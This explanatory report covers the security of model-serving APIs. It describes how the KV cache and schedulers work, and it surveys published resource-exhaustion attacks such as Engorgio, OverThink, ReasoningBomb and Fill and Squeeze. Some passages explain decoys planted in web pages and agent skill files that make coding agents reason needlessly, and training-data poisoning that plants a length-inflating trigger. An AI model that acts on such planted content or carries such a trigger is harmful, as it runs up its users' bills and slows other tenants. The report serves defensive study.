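# Security of model-serving APIs: resource exhaustion, side channels and version changes

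## What happens to a request inside a model-serving API, and who might attack it?

A model-serving API is an interface that lets a program send text, called a prompt, to a language model on someone else's hardware and receive the model's response. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way, and cloud firms host models from many developers. Software such as customer-service chatbots and coding agents often sends its prompts to one of these services. Because the hardware is expensive, providers run requests from many customers, called tenants, on the same graphics processors (GPUs) at once.

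Such a service can fail its customers in three ways. It can become slow, unreachable or ruinously expensive, which is a loss of availability. An outsider can learn what a customer asked or what the model answered, which is a loss of confidentiality. Or the model behind a name can differ from the one the customer chose and tested, which puts the model's identity in doubt. An attacker can cause any of these failures without breaking encryption or stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Many of the vulnerabilities come from the measures that make serving affordable.

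### From the customer to the model and back

Commercial providers publish little about their serving software, so most of what outsiders know comes from open-source engines, above all vLLM. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through that engine's code as of August 2025. Other engines work similarly. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten mainstream schedulers. All ten work in steps and, by default, admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

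A request reaches the provider over an encrypted connection, normally using TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. It carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider usually authenticates the request just by checking this key, so it can't distinguish the customer from anyone else who has the key.

A rate limiter then checks the account's recent usage. OpenAI, for example, limits requests and tokens per minute and per day for each organisation and project, not for each user. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models process and generate and that providers use for billing. A customer who exceeds a limit gets the error code 429. The code 503 means that the model is overloaded, regardless of that customer's usage.

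Next the server splits the prompt into tokens, attaches settings such as the maximum response length, and passes the request to an engine, which is one running copy of the model. If there are several engines, vLLM picks the least loaded, counting each waiting request as four running ones. The request then joins that engine's waiting queue.

Each step of the engine is one pass through the model. At every step, the scheduler first makes room for running requests and then admits waiting ones if any room is left. An admitted request starts with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the response. Decoding then produces one token per pass until the model emits an end marker, the text matches a stop phrase the customer set, or the response reaches its length limit. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits it. During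 decoding, the GPU has to load all of the weights from memory to compute a single token, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

Chat products generally stream the response, meaning the server sends each token, or a small group of them, as soon as the engine produces it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each message visible. During streaming, an error can occur after the server has already reported success, so OpenAI sends the error as an event inside the stream. When the response is complete, the engine releases the memory and the provider bills for the prompt and response tokens, usually at different prices.

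Engineers measure serving speed with two numbers. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the response, so it includes the wait in the queue and the prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between successive tokens after that. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean TTFT of 0.15 seconds and a mean TPOT of about 35 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, running on one L40S GPU under normal traffic. At that rate, a 500-token response takes about 17 seconds, nearly all of it decoding.

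### The KV cache and its size

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses every preceding token to produce the next one. For each token, each layer of the model computes a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on to them. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the engine keeps them in a store in GPU memory called the KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

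The price is memory, and the amount per token follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several parallel units within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Qwen's published configuration for its Qwen3-8B model has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and numbers of 2 bytes each. Each token therefore takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes. This design already saves memory because the model's 32 attention heads share the 8 key-value heads in groups of four. Without this sharing, each token would take four times as much.

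The L40S has 48 GB of memory, of which Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90 percent, or 43.2 GB. The model's files in Qwen's repository, almost entirely weights, total 16.4 GB. That leaves about 26.8 GB, enough for roughly 180,000 tokens. The true figure is somewhat lower because the computation also needs working memory, which vLLM measures with a trial pass at start-up.

A total of 180,000 tokens would hold 180 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. But the model's configuration allows up to 40,960 tokens in one request, and a request of that length takes 6 GB, so only four of them fit.

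All tenants on the engine share this pool. vLLM divides it into blocks of 16 tokens and allocates them as requests grow, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. If too few blocks are free, the scheduler either makes the new request wait or evicts a running one, whose keys and values the engine must later recompute. Wang and colleagues designed their scheduler experiments around this shortage of blocks.

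### Three ways to save work, and what they make requests share

Decoding has to load all the weights at each step, so an engine can use batching to serve dozens of requests with the same load. In older batching, the whole batch waited until its longest response was complete. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave at each step, so a short request no longer waits for a long one to end, and the GPU is seldom underused.

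Requests in the same batch share a step. Sun and Xiao report that vLLM on an L40S by default puts at most 2,048 tokens and 256 requests into a step, and that every request in the step gets its next token when the step ends. A fuller step takes longer, so putting more requests in a step raises the provider's throughput but also slightly raises each customer's TPOT. To keep one long prompt from taking up a whole step, the engine can split the prompt's prefill into chunks and spread them over several steps.

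Prefix caching is useful because many prompts begin with the same text. An application may put the same instructions before every question, and a chat resends its earlier turns with each new message. When a new prompt begins with text the engine has already processed, it reuses the stored keys and values and starts prefill where the texts diverge. To find a match, vLLM computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each full block of 16 tokens together with the previous block's hash, so a match at one block implies that all the text up to that point is identical.

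On an L40S GPU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Sun and Xiao found that reusing 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds and reusing 4,096 saves about 300. Reusing tokens does not speed up decoding. The vLLM project measured a throughput loss below 1 percent when no prompts match and a severalfold gain when many do, so it turned reuse on by default.

Requests here share stored blocks as well as capacity. The blocks remain after the request that created them ends, for between five minutes and 24 hours in the commercial services that Sun and Xiao cite, so a quick first token suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. This makes the cache a possible side channel, meaning an observable by-product of computation, such as timing or message size, that reveals private information. Commercial providers therefore restrict reuse to a single organisation, workspace or account. The discussion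 of cache attacks covers how well these restrictions work.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation, which is slow when each pass produces only one token. A faster method guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in a single pass. The guesses can come from a much smaller model or from looking up what followed the same few words earlier in the text. Going from left to right, the engine accepts a guessed token if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the guesser did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the guesser's. At the first rejection, it stops and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, built so that the response has the same statistical distribution as in ordinary decoding.

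With k guesses, a pass yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. Guesses take up places in the shared step and blocks in the shared cache even when the main model rejects them. The pace of the output now also depends on its content, because predictable passages come out in bursts and surprising ones token by token. Someone who sees only the timing of the stream can therefore learn something about the text.

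### Why nobody knows what a request will cost

When the engine admits a request, the length of the prompt is known but the length of the response is not, because the model's output determines when decoding ends. The customer can set a maximum length, but the response may end before reaching it. Response lengths vary even more for models that reason at length before answering. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

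Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. A response can run to 128,000 tokens. At these prices, a 1,000-token prompt costs one cent, and the response to it can cost anywhere from a small fraction of a cent to $6.40.

Rate limiters have to act on this incomplete knowledge, and providers do so differently. OpenAI counts a request against the customer's allowance at the maximum response length or an estimate based on the number of characters, whichever is larger. A high maximum therefore uses up allowance even when the answer is short. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company estimates the input at the start, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any allowance.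 Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* describes reserving the maximum before admitting a request, then returning whatever the response did not use. Reserving tokens protects the provider against unexpectedly long responses but may leave capacity idle. Counting tokens as they are produced avoids this waste, but the provider discovers that a request is huge only after it has started running.

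By contrast, when an ordinary web server returns a stored page, the size of the page is known and the work hardly varies from one visitor to the next. Attackers usually need a large volume of traffic to bring such a server down, so defenders filter requests by number and size. Gu and colleagues point out that a single well-formed prompt of ordinary size can pass these filters and still induce a disproportionate amount of computation. Some inputs can similarly slow a web server by forcing a search pattern or a lookup table into its slowest case. Programmers can usually fix that by replacing the algorithm, but responses of variable length are part of what customers buy from a language model.

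### What a model name refers to

A request also names the model that should answer it. Some names always refer to the same dated version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer version at any time. A security test applies to the version tested, so its results may not hold for an alias that now points to a different version.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to another version. Anthropic states that every Claude model ID is a fixed snapshot, including the undated IDs it has used since Claude 4.6. For earlier generations, the short names in its API were pointers to dated versions. The list of snapshots and aliases on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has a single undated entry, `gpt-6-astra`, and a customer cannot tell from the name whether it will keep pointing to the same version. On 7 October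 2026 OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, which follows the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls that name a snapshot in its changelog, although it works as an alias.

Even a true snapshot fixes less than one might expect, since much of a service's behaviour comes from things other than the weights:

- A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts before the user's text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page links to the one that the company uses in its own apps, so the same model can behave differently in the app and through the API.
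- Quantisation means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, at some loss of precision. The incentive is strong: halving the weights of Qwen3-8B would free room for about 56,000 more tokens of KV cache on the same GPU.
- Serving software affects results too. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26 lacks the routines that would make a response independent of the other requests in its batch, so the same prompt can produce different text at a busy moment.
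- Default settings apply whenever the customer leaves something out. On Databricks, Claude Sonnet 4 stops after 1,000 output tokens unless the customer sets another maximum, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no such default.
- Filters stand around the model and refuse some requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Customers can have another Claude model retry what the classifiers decline, in which case the model that answers is not the one that the request named.

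### Five positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do depends mostly on where the attacker stands along this path.

A paying tenant has an account, some money and no special access. In the attack that Wang and colleagues study, such a tenant can threaten availability for everyone on the same engine by sending requests that fill memory the others need. A tenant can also threaten confidentiality. Sun and Xiao assume an attacker who has a few ordinary accounts, stays within the rate limits and knows nothing about other tenants' traffic. If tenants share a cache, this attacker can find out whether someone else has recently sent a particular text by timing only their own requests.

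An attacker who writes content that the model will read may have no account. Models that search the web or answer questions about documents take in text from strangers, and Gu and colleagues list retrieved content among the channels through which an attacker can increase a model's workload. This threatens availability and the customer's budget. The request uses the customer's key and the customer pays for it, so limits on suspicious accounts do not help.

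A network observer sits between the customer and the provider, perhaps on the customer's wireless network or at an internet company that carries the traffic. The observer cannot read the messages but can see their size and timing, which threatens confidentiality. Researchers have recovered information about conversations from packet sizes and from the timing of speculative decoding.

Someone who steals an API key can send requests as the customer. The provider bills the victim for these requests, which also use up the victim's rate limits, so availability suffers first. A spending cap limits the loss. Anthropic sets it at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month for its three standard tiers and negotiates limits individually with larger customers. But once the account reaches the cap, requests fail and the victim's product stops working until the start of the next month, unless the victim obtains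 a higher limit. The theft also threatens confidentiality, because restricting a cache to one account doesn't protect it from someone inside that account.

The last possible attacker is a dishonest relay or provider. A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to a model provider under its own account, often at a lower price or from a country where the provider does not sell. The customer's TLS connection ends at the relay, so the relay can read every prompt and response. A relay, or a provider that hosts the model itself, can also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. The customer therefore has to trust them both to keep the data confidential and to run the right model. Even an honest relay can weaken confidentiality. Sun and Xiao have observed relays that merge their clients' identities, so unrelated clients share a cache that the provider meant to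 restrict to a single account.

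## How can one request cost far more than it appears to?

Amplification is the computation used by a hostile request divided by the computation used by a comparable ordinary one. At an amplification of ten, 1,000 hostile requests use as much computation as 10,000 ordinary ones, but they may stay within a per-minute request limit that would block many of the 10,000.

Gu and colleagues find that most attacks of this kind make some stage inside the system process more items than it would for an ordinary input. In a language model, the items are usually generated tokens. The work rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, and each token takes slightly more work than the one before because the engine has to read a longer KV cache.

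Researchers also use "amplification" to mean the number of tokens generated divided by the number of tokens in the prompt. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 286.7 for its shortest prompts. By this measure, even an ordinary 20-token question with a 200-token answer has an amplification of ten. The responses behind the 286.7 figure were about 15 times longer than the same models' replies to short factual questions.

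### Sponge examples

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, which are inputs chosen to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. Some hardware saves work by skipping multiplications by zero, so some sponge examples are chosen to leave few zeros among the network's intermediate values. Others target translation models by packing unusually many tokens into a sentence, so that every step of the translation takes more computation.

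These methods don't carry over well to current language models. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the extra tokens mainly added work in cross-attention, a component that links the reading and writing halves of a translation model. Most chat models aren't divided into these halves. According to Gu and colleagues, ordinary GPU software also generally doesn't skip arbitrary zeros. Attackers have therefore turned to making responses longer.

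### Delaying the end of a response

At each step of decoding, the end marker, or end-of-sequence token, has some probability. If that probability never exceeds q, and the length limit leaves room for R more tokens, the expected number of further tokens is at least

(1 − (1 − q)^R) / q

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound, which is about 1/q when the token limit is much larger than 1/q. With a constant 1-in-500 chance of stopping at each token, the average response is 500 tokens long. At 1 in 5,000, the average would be 5,000 tokens, or about 4,000 with a limit of 8,192.

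Engorgio, the attack by Dong and colleagues, directly lowers q, the probability of the end marker. Because the marker's position can't be predicted, the method adds up this probability over all positions and searches for a prompt that makes the sum small. A second term favours text to which the model assigns a high probability, which keeps the response going. The search requires the model's weights because it uses gradients, which show how each change to the prompt would alter the result. On six base models (models without training to follow instructions), the prompts produced text longer than 90 percent of the maximum length, compared with 0 to 40 percent for normal prompts.

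*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoDoS, an attack that needs no access to the model's weights. It asks for an enormous amount of content instead of suppressing the end marker. An auxiliary model splits a question into sub-questions that do not overlap, expands each one, and rewrites the accompanying instructions until the target answers nearly all the sub-questions at length. The prompt also asks for less text than the attacker wants, because some models have learned to cut very long answers short. GPT-4o mini's responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

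### Provoking needless reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps as output but often hide them from the user. The number of tokens varies with the question, and harder questions don't always use more. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found that three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They hypothesize that a long puzzle made of small, checkable steps gives a model many chances to find an error and go back, while a model that cannot check its steps has less reason to continue.

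ReasoningBomb automates the search for such puzzles by training one language model to write short, natural-sounding problems that make other models generate many tokens. Running the target to count its tokens takes longer as the prompts improve, up to 191 seconds for the strongest ones, so Liu and colleagues score each attempt with a small network instead. It predicts the output length from the target's internal state just after the target has read the prompt, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.75 on the training data and 0.56 on a different model. Training this way requires an open model on the attacker's own hardware, but the finished prompts also work on services that the attacker can only query.

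Without this training, the same attacker model produced puzzles that drew 12,201 tokens on average, about two thirds of the 18,759 drawn after training. Competition mathematics problems drew 11,926. A hostile prompt of this kind therefore differs from a hard question mostly in its purpose, and detectors have trouble with it. With Qwen3-32B as the target, a filter for improbable text combined with a language model as judge flagged 0.2 percent of these puzzles. The same combination flagged every Engorgio prompt, since those read as gibberish, and every AutoDoS prompt.

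In the Chatter Attack, Miao and colleagues search for a 20-token prefix that makes the model begin its reasoning with a short phrase of doubt. A short target is much easier to reach than a long response, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Because the phrase's effect can fade over thousands of tokens, the search also rewards prefixes that make the model attend to the phrase whenever it reconsiders a step and that keep its next-token predictions uncertain. A second version, for attackers without access to the model's weights, replaces gradients with a statistical search.

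### Teaching a model not to stop

A model learns from its training examples when to end a response, so someone who can add examples can teach it to keep writing. In denial-of-service poisoning, which Kuofeng Gao and colleagues described in 2024, the added examples pair a trigger with extremely long output. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger, and then writes until it reaches the output limit. Companies that fine-tune a model on data collected from outsiders have the most reason to worry, because the attacker needs a way into the training data. Gu and colleagues treat poisoning as a way to deliver an attack rather than a separate mechanism. An attacker who tampers with the stored weights can delay the marker that ends a response in the same way.

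Zhang and colleagues compared AutoDoS with five variants from the poisoning study on three models. The variants produced between 112 and 6,578 tokens on average, well short of the 8,192 or 16,384 that AutoDoS reached. But they assumed an attacker who cannot change the training data, so the comparison gives little evidence about a model that has learned a trigger.

### Who pays for the extra tokens?

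At Claude Fable 5.1's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token response costs 3.5 cents. A hostile prompt of the same length that produces a 6,800-token response costs 35 cents, ten times as much. The response is 13.6 times as long, but the total rises only tenfold because the price of the prompt stays the same.

In the direct case, the attacker sends the prompt. On a pay-as-you-go account, the attacker pays the whole 35 cents, and 100,000 such requests cost $35,000. The provider receives its normal price, although other customers may have to wait. If the attacker uses a stolen key, its owner pays. On a flat-fee subscription, the attacker pays the same whether the response has 500 tokens or 6,800, and the provider absorbs the difference. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who holds several flat-fee subscriptions and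 stays within the message quota of each.

In an indirect attack, the attacker raises the cost of someone else's request without contacting the provider. OverThink does this by hiding a decoy problem in a web page or document that the model will read while answering a user's question. The model works through the decoy, then answers the question correctly, with little or no trace of the decoy in the answer. The user therefore has no reason to complain, and the company that runs the application may notice only a larger bill.

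Suppose a company's assistant handles 100,000 of the 3.5-cent requests a day, for $3,500. If it reads a poisoned page in one of every ten requests, and the page makes those requests cost ten times as much, the daily bill rises to $6,650. The attacker pays only to publish the page. *CODE* (2026) applies the same idea to document collections that a company's assistant searches. Miao and colleagues mention that a dishonest relay could also alter its customers' prompts to run up their bills.

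Tool-using agents give attackers more opportunities because they choose much of what they read and act on it over many steps without a person checking each one. The 2026 revision of *OverThink* tests three coding agents with decoys in README files, source code and skill files, which are packaged instructions for agents. The skill files worked best, raising the amount of reasoning 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code. All the resulting programs passed their tests.

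With the other two file types, Claude Code's reasoning grew by at most 1.4 times, an effect Kumar and colleagues call negligible, but its other output more than doubled because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys. Counting only reasoning tokens therefore understates the cost. Anything this extra work adds to the conversation can also be sent again as input at every later step. The paper also describes another attack, OTORA, which first provokes needless tool calls and then lengthens the reasoning.

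### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Models tested | Ordinary baseline | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | The model's weights | 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters | 100 everyday prompts | Responses about 2 to 13 times longer |
| AutoDoS | Ability to send prompts | 11 models from six families | Benign questions from eight datasets | Latency up more than 250 times |
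| OverThink | Control of something the model reads, and queries to it or a similar model | Nine reasoning models | The same question with clean content | Up to 46 times more reasoning tokens |
| ReasoningBomb | An open model for training, and ordinary access to the target | Seven open and three commercial models | Short factual questions (1,158 tokens) and everyday reasoning questions (4,267) | 18,759 completion tokens on average |
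| Chatter Attack | The weights, or many queries for the second version | Three open reasoning models, then online services | The same question without the prefix | Up to 31.5 times more output tokens |

The results in the last column measure different things. AutoDoS has by far the largest number, which comes from a single model, Ministral, on a simulated server, where latency rose from 0.586 to 147 seconds. For three other models, latency rose by a factor of 20 to 106. In each ordinary case, the reported latency is one divided by the throughput, so it appears to measure server time per completed request rather than how long a user waits. If so, it also depends on how many requests the server can run at once, unlike a token count.

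Ratios also depend heavily on the baseline. OverThink's 46-fold increase is for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of easy questions about short passages, where reasoning rose from 160 to 7,440 tokens. On FreshQA, whose questions came with much longer web articles, reasoning rose only 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150 tokens, although the decoy added nearly as many tokens.

The bill increases even less, because the customer pays for the article either way. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, o1's token counts would make the SQuAD request 34 times as expensive, but the FreshQA request only about four times as expensive.

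Length limits also cap the increase an experiment can measure. The Chatter Attack experiments stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model behind the 31.5-fold figure normally used 424 tokens for a school mathematics problem, so no attack could have lengthened its responses more than 39-fold. QwQ-32B normally used 3,956 tokens on questions from a different set, so its maximum increase was about fourfold. In the ReasoningBomb tests, one model's responses averaged 32,530 tokens, almost exactly the limit, so a stronger attack would have scored no better.

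Would it help to run all the attacks on the same models? Three of the papers did retest their rivals, and each found its own attack far stronger:

- Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts to ten models and got shorter responses than from simple factual questions. The original attack tunes each prompt to a model whose weights are available, so this was a test of transfer.
- Kumar and colleagues report a 1.12-fold increase for ReasoningBomb on o1, against 14.6-fold for OverThink. ReasoningBomb was built for direct prompts, and this test used questions with retrieved articles.
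- Miao and colleagues tried four variants of OverThink on the small DeepSeek model. The best one doubled the response length on school mathematics.

An attack tuned to one setting is much less effective in another, and researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully. To rank attacks fairly, a third party would need to test them all with the same questions, limits and search budget.

### What holds on commercial services, and under a cap

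Engorgio's results and the Chatter Attack's 31.5-fold figure both depend on having the model's weights. When Miao and colleagues sent online services prefixes optimised on small open models, DeepSeek-R1 produced about 1.2 times as much output as usual on school mathematics, and OpenAI's o3 about 2.2 times. The version of the attack that doesn't use gradients multiplied the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output by about 12 on school mathematics, from 240 to 2,860 tokens, and by 2.5 to 3.2 on three harder benchmarks.

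The other attacks work on commercial services without the target's weights. ReasoningBomb prompts of up to 256 tokens drew 24,701 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21,646 from Gemini 3 and 6,783 from GPT-5, between 4.5 and 9 times what these models used on everyday reasoning questions. AutoDoS drew even more from Claude, 32,285 tokens, but its prompts averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so they are easier to spot and cost a paying attacker more. OverThink increased reasoning in all nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

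These models are mostly from 2025, but newer ones are also vulnerable. On FreshQA with a decoy, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. The higher count does not necessarily mean greater amplification, because a newer model may also reason longer on ordinary questions. But OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 use nearly the same number of tokens without the attack, and the attack increased that number fourfold in o3-mini and sixfold in GPT-5.

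Commercial and open-source filters against malicious instructions, including Meta's Llama Guard, flagged none of the OverThink decoys that Kumar and colleagues tested. Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better. It removed the effect of general-purpose decoys, but decoys written to fit a particular document still increased the amount of reasoning by half. Paraphrasing also made the answers less accurate.

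An output cap reduces the damage whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, with one request in ten hostile. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens, the hostile requests took 64.3 percent of the computing time, each taking about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. Caps of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens reduced that ratio to about 12, 7 and 3.4. In a simulation with the Chatter Attack, a cap of 8,192 tokens cut the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 6.2, compared with 2.2 under ordinary traffic. Such a cap would also interrupt legitimate work, because seven of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested needed more than 8,192 tokens on average for competition mathematics.

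## When does an expensive request slow down everyone else?

Researchers disagree about how much one customer's long responses harm the others. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten or fewer hostile requests a minute can cut a service's throughput to about 1 percent of normal. But in February 2026, Wang and colleagues found that on a modern serving engine, long responses alone barely delay anyone except the customer who requested them. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the two teams' servers and in how much free memory those servers had.

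### Where ThinkTrap's collapse happened

ThinkTrap searches for short prompts that produce very long responses, using only the target's replies. It represents each candidate prompt as a short list of numbers, turns the list into text using an open model's vocabulary, sends the text to the target and counts the tokens that come back. An evolutionary algorithm then builds new lists from those that produced the longest responses. Li and colleagues tried this on eight models, with responses capped at 4,096 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a search costing between 2 and 10 cents found prompts that reached the cap. The prompts transferred poorly to unrelated models, most of which answered in fewer than 800 tokens.

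These tests show that the prompts lengthen responses from commercial models, but they don't show that the prompts slow down a commercial service. The abstract is easy to misread because the 1 percent figure comes directly after a sentence about commercial services. Li and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they ran every stress test on private or university servers and sent commercial services only a limited number of queries at normal rates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the 1 percent figure in their conference slides to a "simulated deployment" that received 5 to 10 hostile prompts a minute.

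It's less clear which server produced that figure. The paper's introduction mentions 16 Ascend processors and five hostile requests a minute, but the experiment Li and colleagues describe in detail used four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018, to run an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ten hostile prompts arrived each minute, and responses could run to 32,768 tokens. The server used Transformers, a general-purpose library whose standard generation function runs a fixed batch until the longest response ends. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had risen from 4 to 8 GB, and many requests then failed or timed out.

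Capping the responses at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed markedly with a cap of 256 tokens and remained stable only at 128. Ten 256-token responses a minute come to just 43 tokens per second, so this server had very little capacity.

### Why long responses need not delay other tenants

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one L40S GPU with a batch size of 16. They replaced part of the traffic with prompts from LoopLLM, an attack that makes models repeat themselves at length. When 50 to 75 percent of requests were hostile, ordinary users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7 percent. Their time per output token rose by 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7 percent. This implies a baseline of about 70 milliseconds, twice the 35 in the team's main experiments, so the load was probably different.

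TTFT hardly changes because of continuous batching. Suppose a hostile request holds one of the 16 places in the batch for ten minutes. The other 15 places keep turning over as shorter responses finish, and a new request takes the next one that opens. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average extra wait that one hostile request causes:

extra TTFT ≤ T_prefill / B

T_prefill is the time needed to process the hostile prompt, and B is the number of places. If prefill takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the extra wait is at most 6.25 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the hostile response, so a response of 30,000 tokens delays a new request no more than one of 300 tokens.

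The limit holds only while the batch has some slack (for 16 places, utilisation below about 94 percent) and the KV cache has room. The percentage of hostile requests is a poor guide to either condition, because a server with little traffic can stay half empty even when 75 percent of its requests are hostile.

TPOT, by contrast, rises because the GPU reads the stored keys and values of every running request at each decoding step, so a fuller cache makes the step longer for everyone. Wang and colleagues timed the individual GPU operations and found that attention, the operation that reads the cache, slowed as the cache filled, while the others hardly changed. A tenant can therefore estimate how full the shared cache is from the pace of their own responses.

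### What happens when the KV cache is full

Before vLLM admits the first request in line, it checks whether enough memory blocks are free. If that request needs 200 blocks and only 100 are free, vLLM admits no requests, even if the next one needs only ten. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. The GPU may have spare computing capacity, but everyone in the queue waits until 200 blocks are free. Blocks become free only when a running request finishes or the scheduler evicts one, and an attacker's requests for long responses are slow to finish.

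Running requests need more memory too, because their responses keep growing. If no block is left, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. This is called preemption. The time needed to restore a request that had reached L tokens, counting both prompt and response, depends on what the engine did with its keys and values:

- If the engine discarded them: T_recover = T_prefill(L)
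- If the engine moved them to the CPU's memory: T_recover = S(L) / bandwidth

Here T_prefill(L) is the time to reprocess L tokens, S(L) is the size of their keys and values, and the bandwidth is that of the link between CPU and GPU. Recent versions of vLLM discard the keys and values and recompute them, while older versions commonly moved them over this link.

For a Qwen3-8B request of 4,096 tokens, S(L) is about 604 MB, which takes at least 19 milliseconds to copy back over a 32 GB/s link. Recomputing it would take about 300 milliseconds, or as long as eight or nine ordinary decoding steps, judging by Sun and Xiao's measurements for a model of similar size on the same type of GPU.

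Wang and colleagues treat the work of recomputing as proportional to the square of the number of tokens (L²), because attention relates each token to all earlier ones. That describes very long texts, but in Sun and Xiao's figures, four times as many tokens take only 4.4 times as long. Wang and colleagues also call their formula an upper bound, since prefix caching and other optimisations can shorten the recovery.

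An attacker can exploit preemption to slow down other customers' requests. When the cache is nearly full, a hostile request that grows by one 16-token block can evict a request of 4,096 tokens. The engine then has to reprocess 256 tokens for each token the attacker added. The evicted customer's response stops partway through, and the restored request needs as much memory as before, so it can be evicted again.

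### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues combine the two effects in an attack called Fill and Squeeze. It fills the cache until new requests have to wait, then keeps memory near its limit so that evictions recur. The table shows ordinary users' mean TTFT on one L40S, followed by the number of evictions per run. ExtendAttack, an earlier attack, gives a model tedious decoding work.

| Hostile traffic | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
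|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s; 0 | 0.13 s; 0 | 0.08 s; 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s; 0 | 0.13 s; 0 | 0.10 s; 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s; 1,104 | 3.46 s; 3,414 | 1.07 s; 89 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s; 538 | 10.55 s; 3,179 | 13.29 s; 773 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | 11.05 s; 618 | 97.83 s; 1,367 | 5.31 s; 1,098 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s; 524 | 104.50 s; 1,380 | 16.08 s; 506 |

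The abstract of the Fill and Squeeze paper reports that time to first token (TTFT) rose to between 75 and 742 times the benign level. That range comes from the plain-text results for Qwen and Gemma, and DeepSeek's 68-fold increase falls just below it. The introduction gives a range of 20 to 280 times relative to earlier attacks, which doesn't obviously follow from the table. Compared with the strongest earlier attack on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze raised mean TTFT about 20-fold on Qwen, 10-fold on Gemma and 1.2-fold on DeepSeek.

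The table also shows that long responses can delay other users when they cause evictions. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack send prompts without tracking the scheduler's state, yet once evictions began, both delayed ordinary users, sometimes by several seconds or more. Engorgio never caused an eviction, and TTFT stayed near normal. In a separate test on Qwen, Wang and colleagues sent only prompts that produce very long responses, without tracking the cache. Mean TTFT still reached 3.57 seconds, compared with 12.12 seconds for the full attack.

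The protection also does not carry over fully to other engines. SGLang, another open-source engine, reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it stops admitting new ones earlier. With Gemma on SGLang, LoopLLM raised mean TTFT to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

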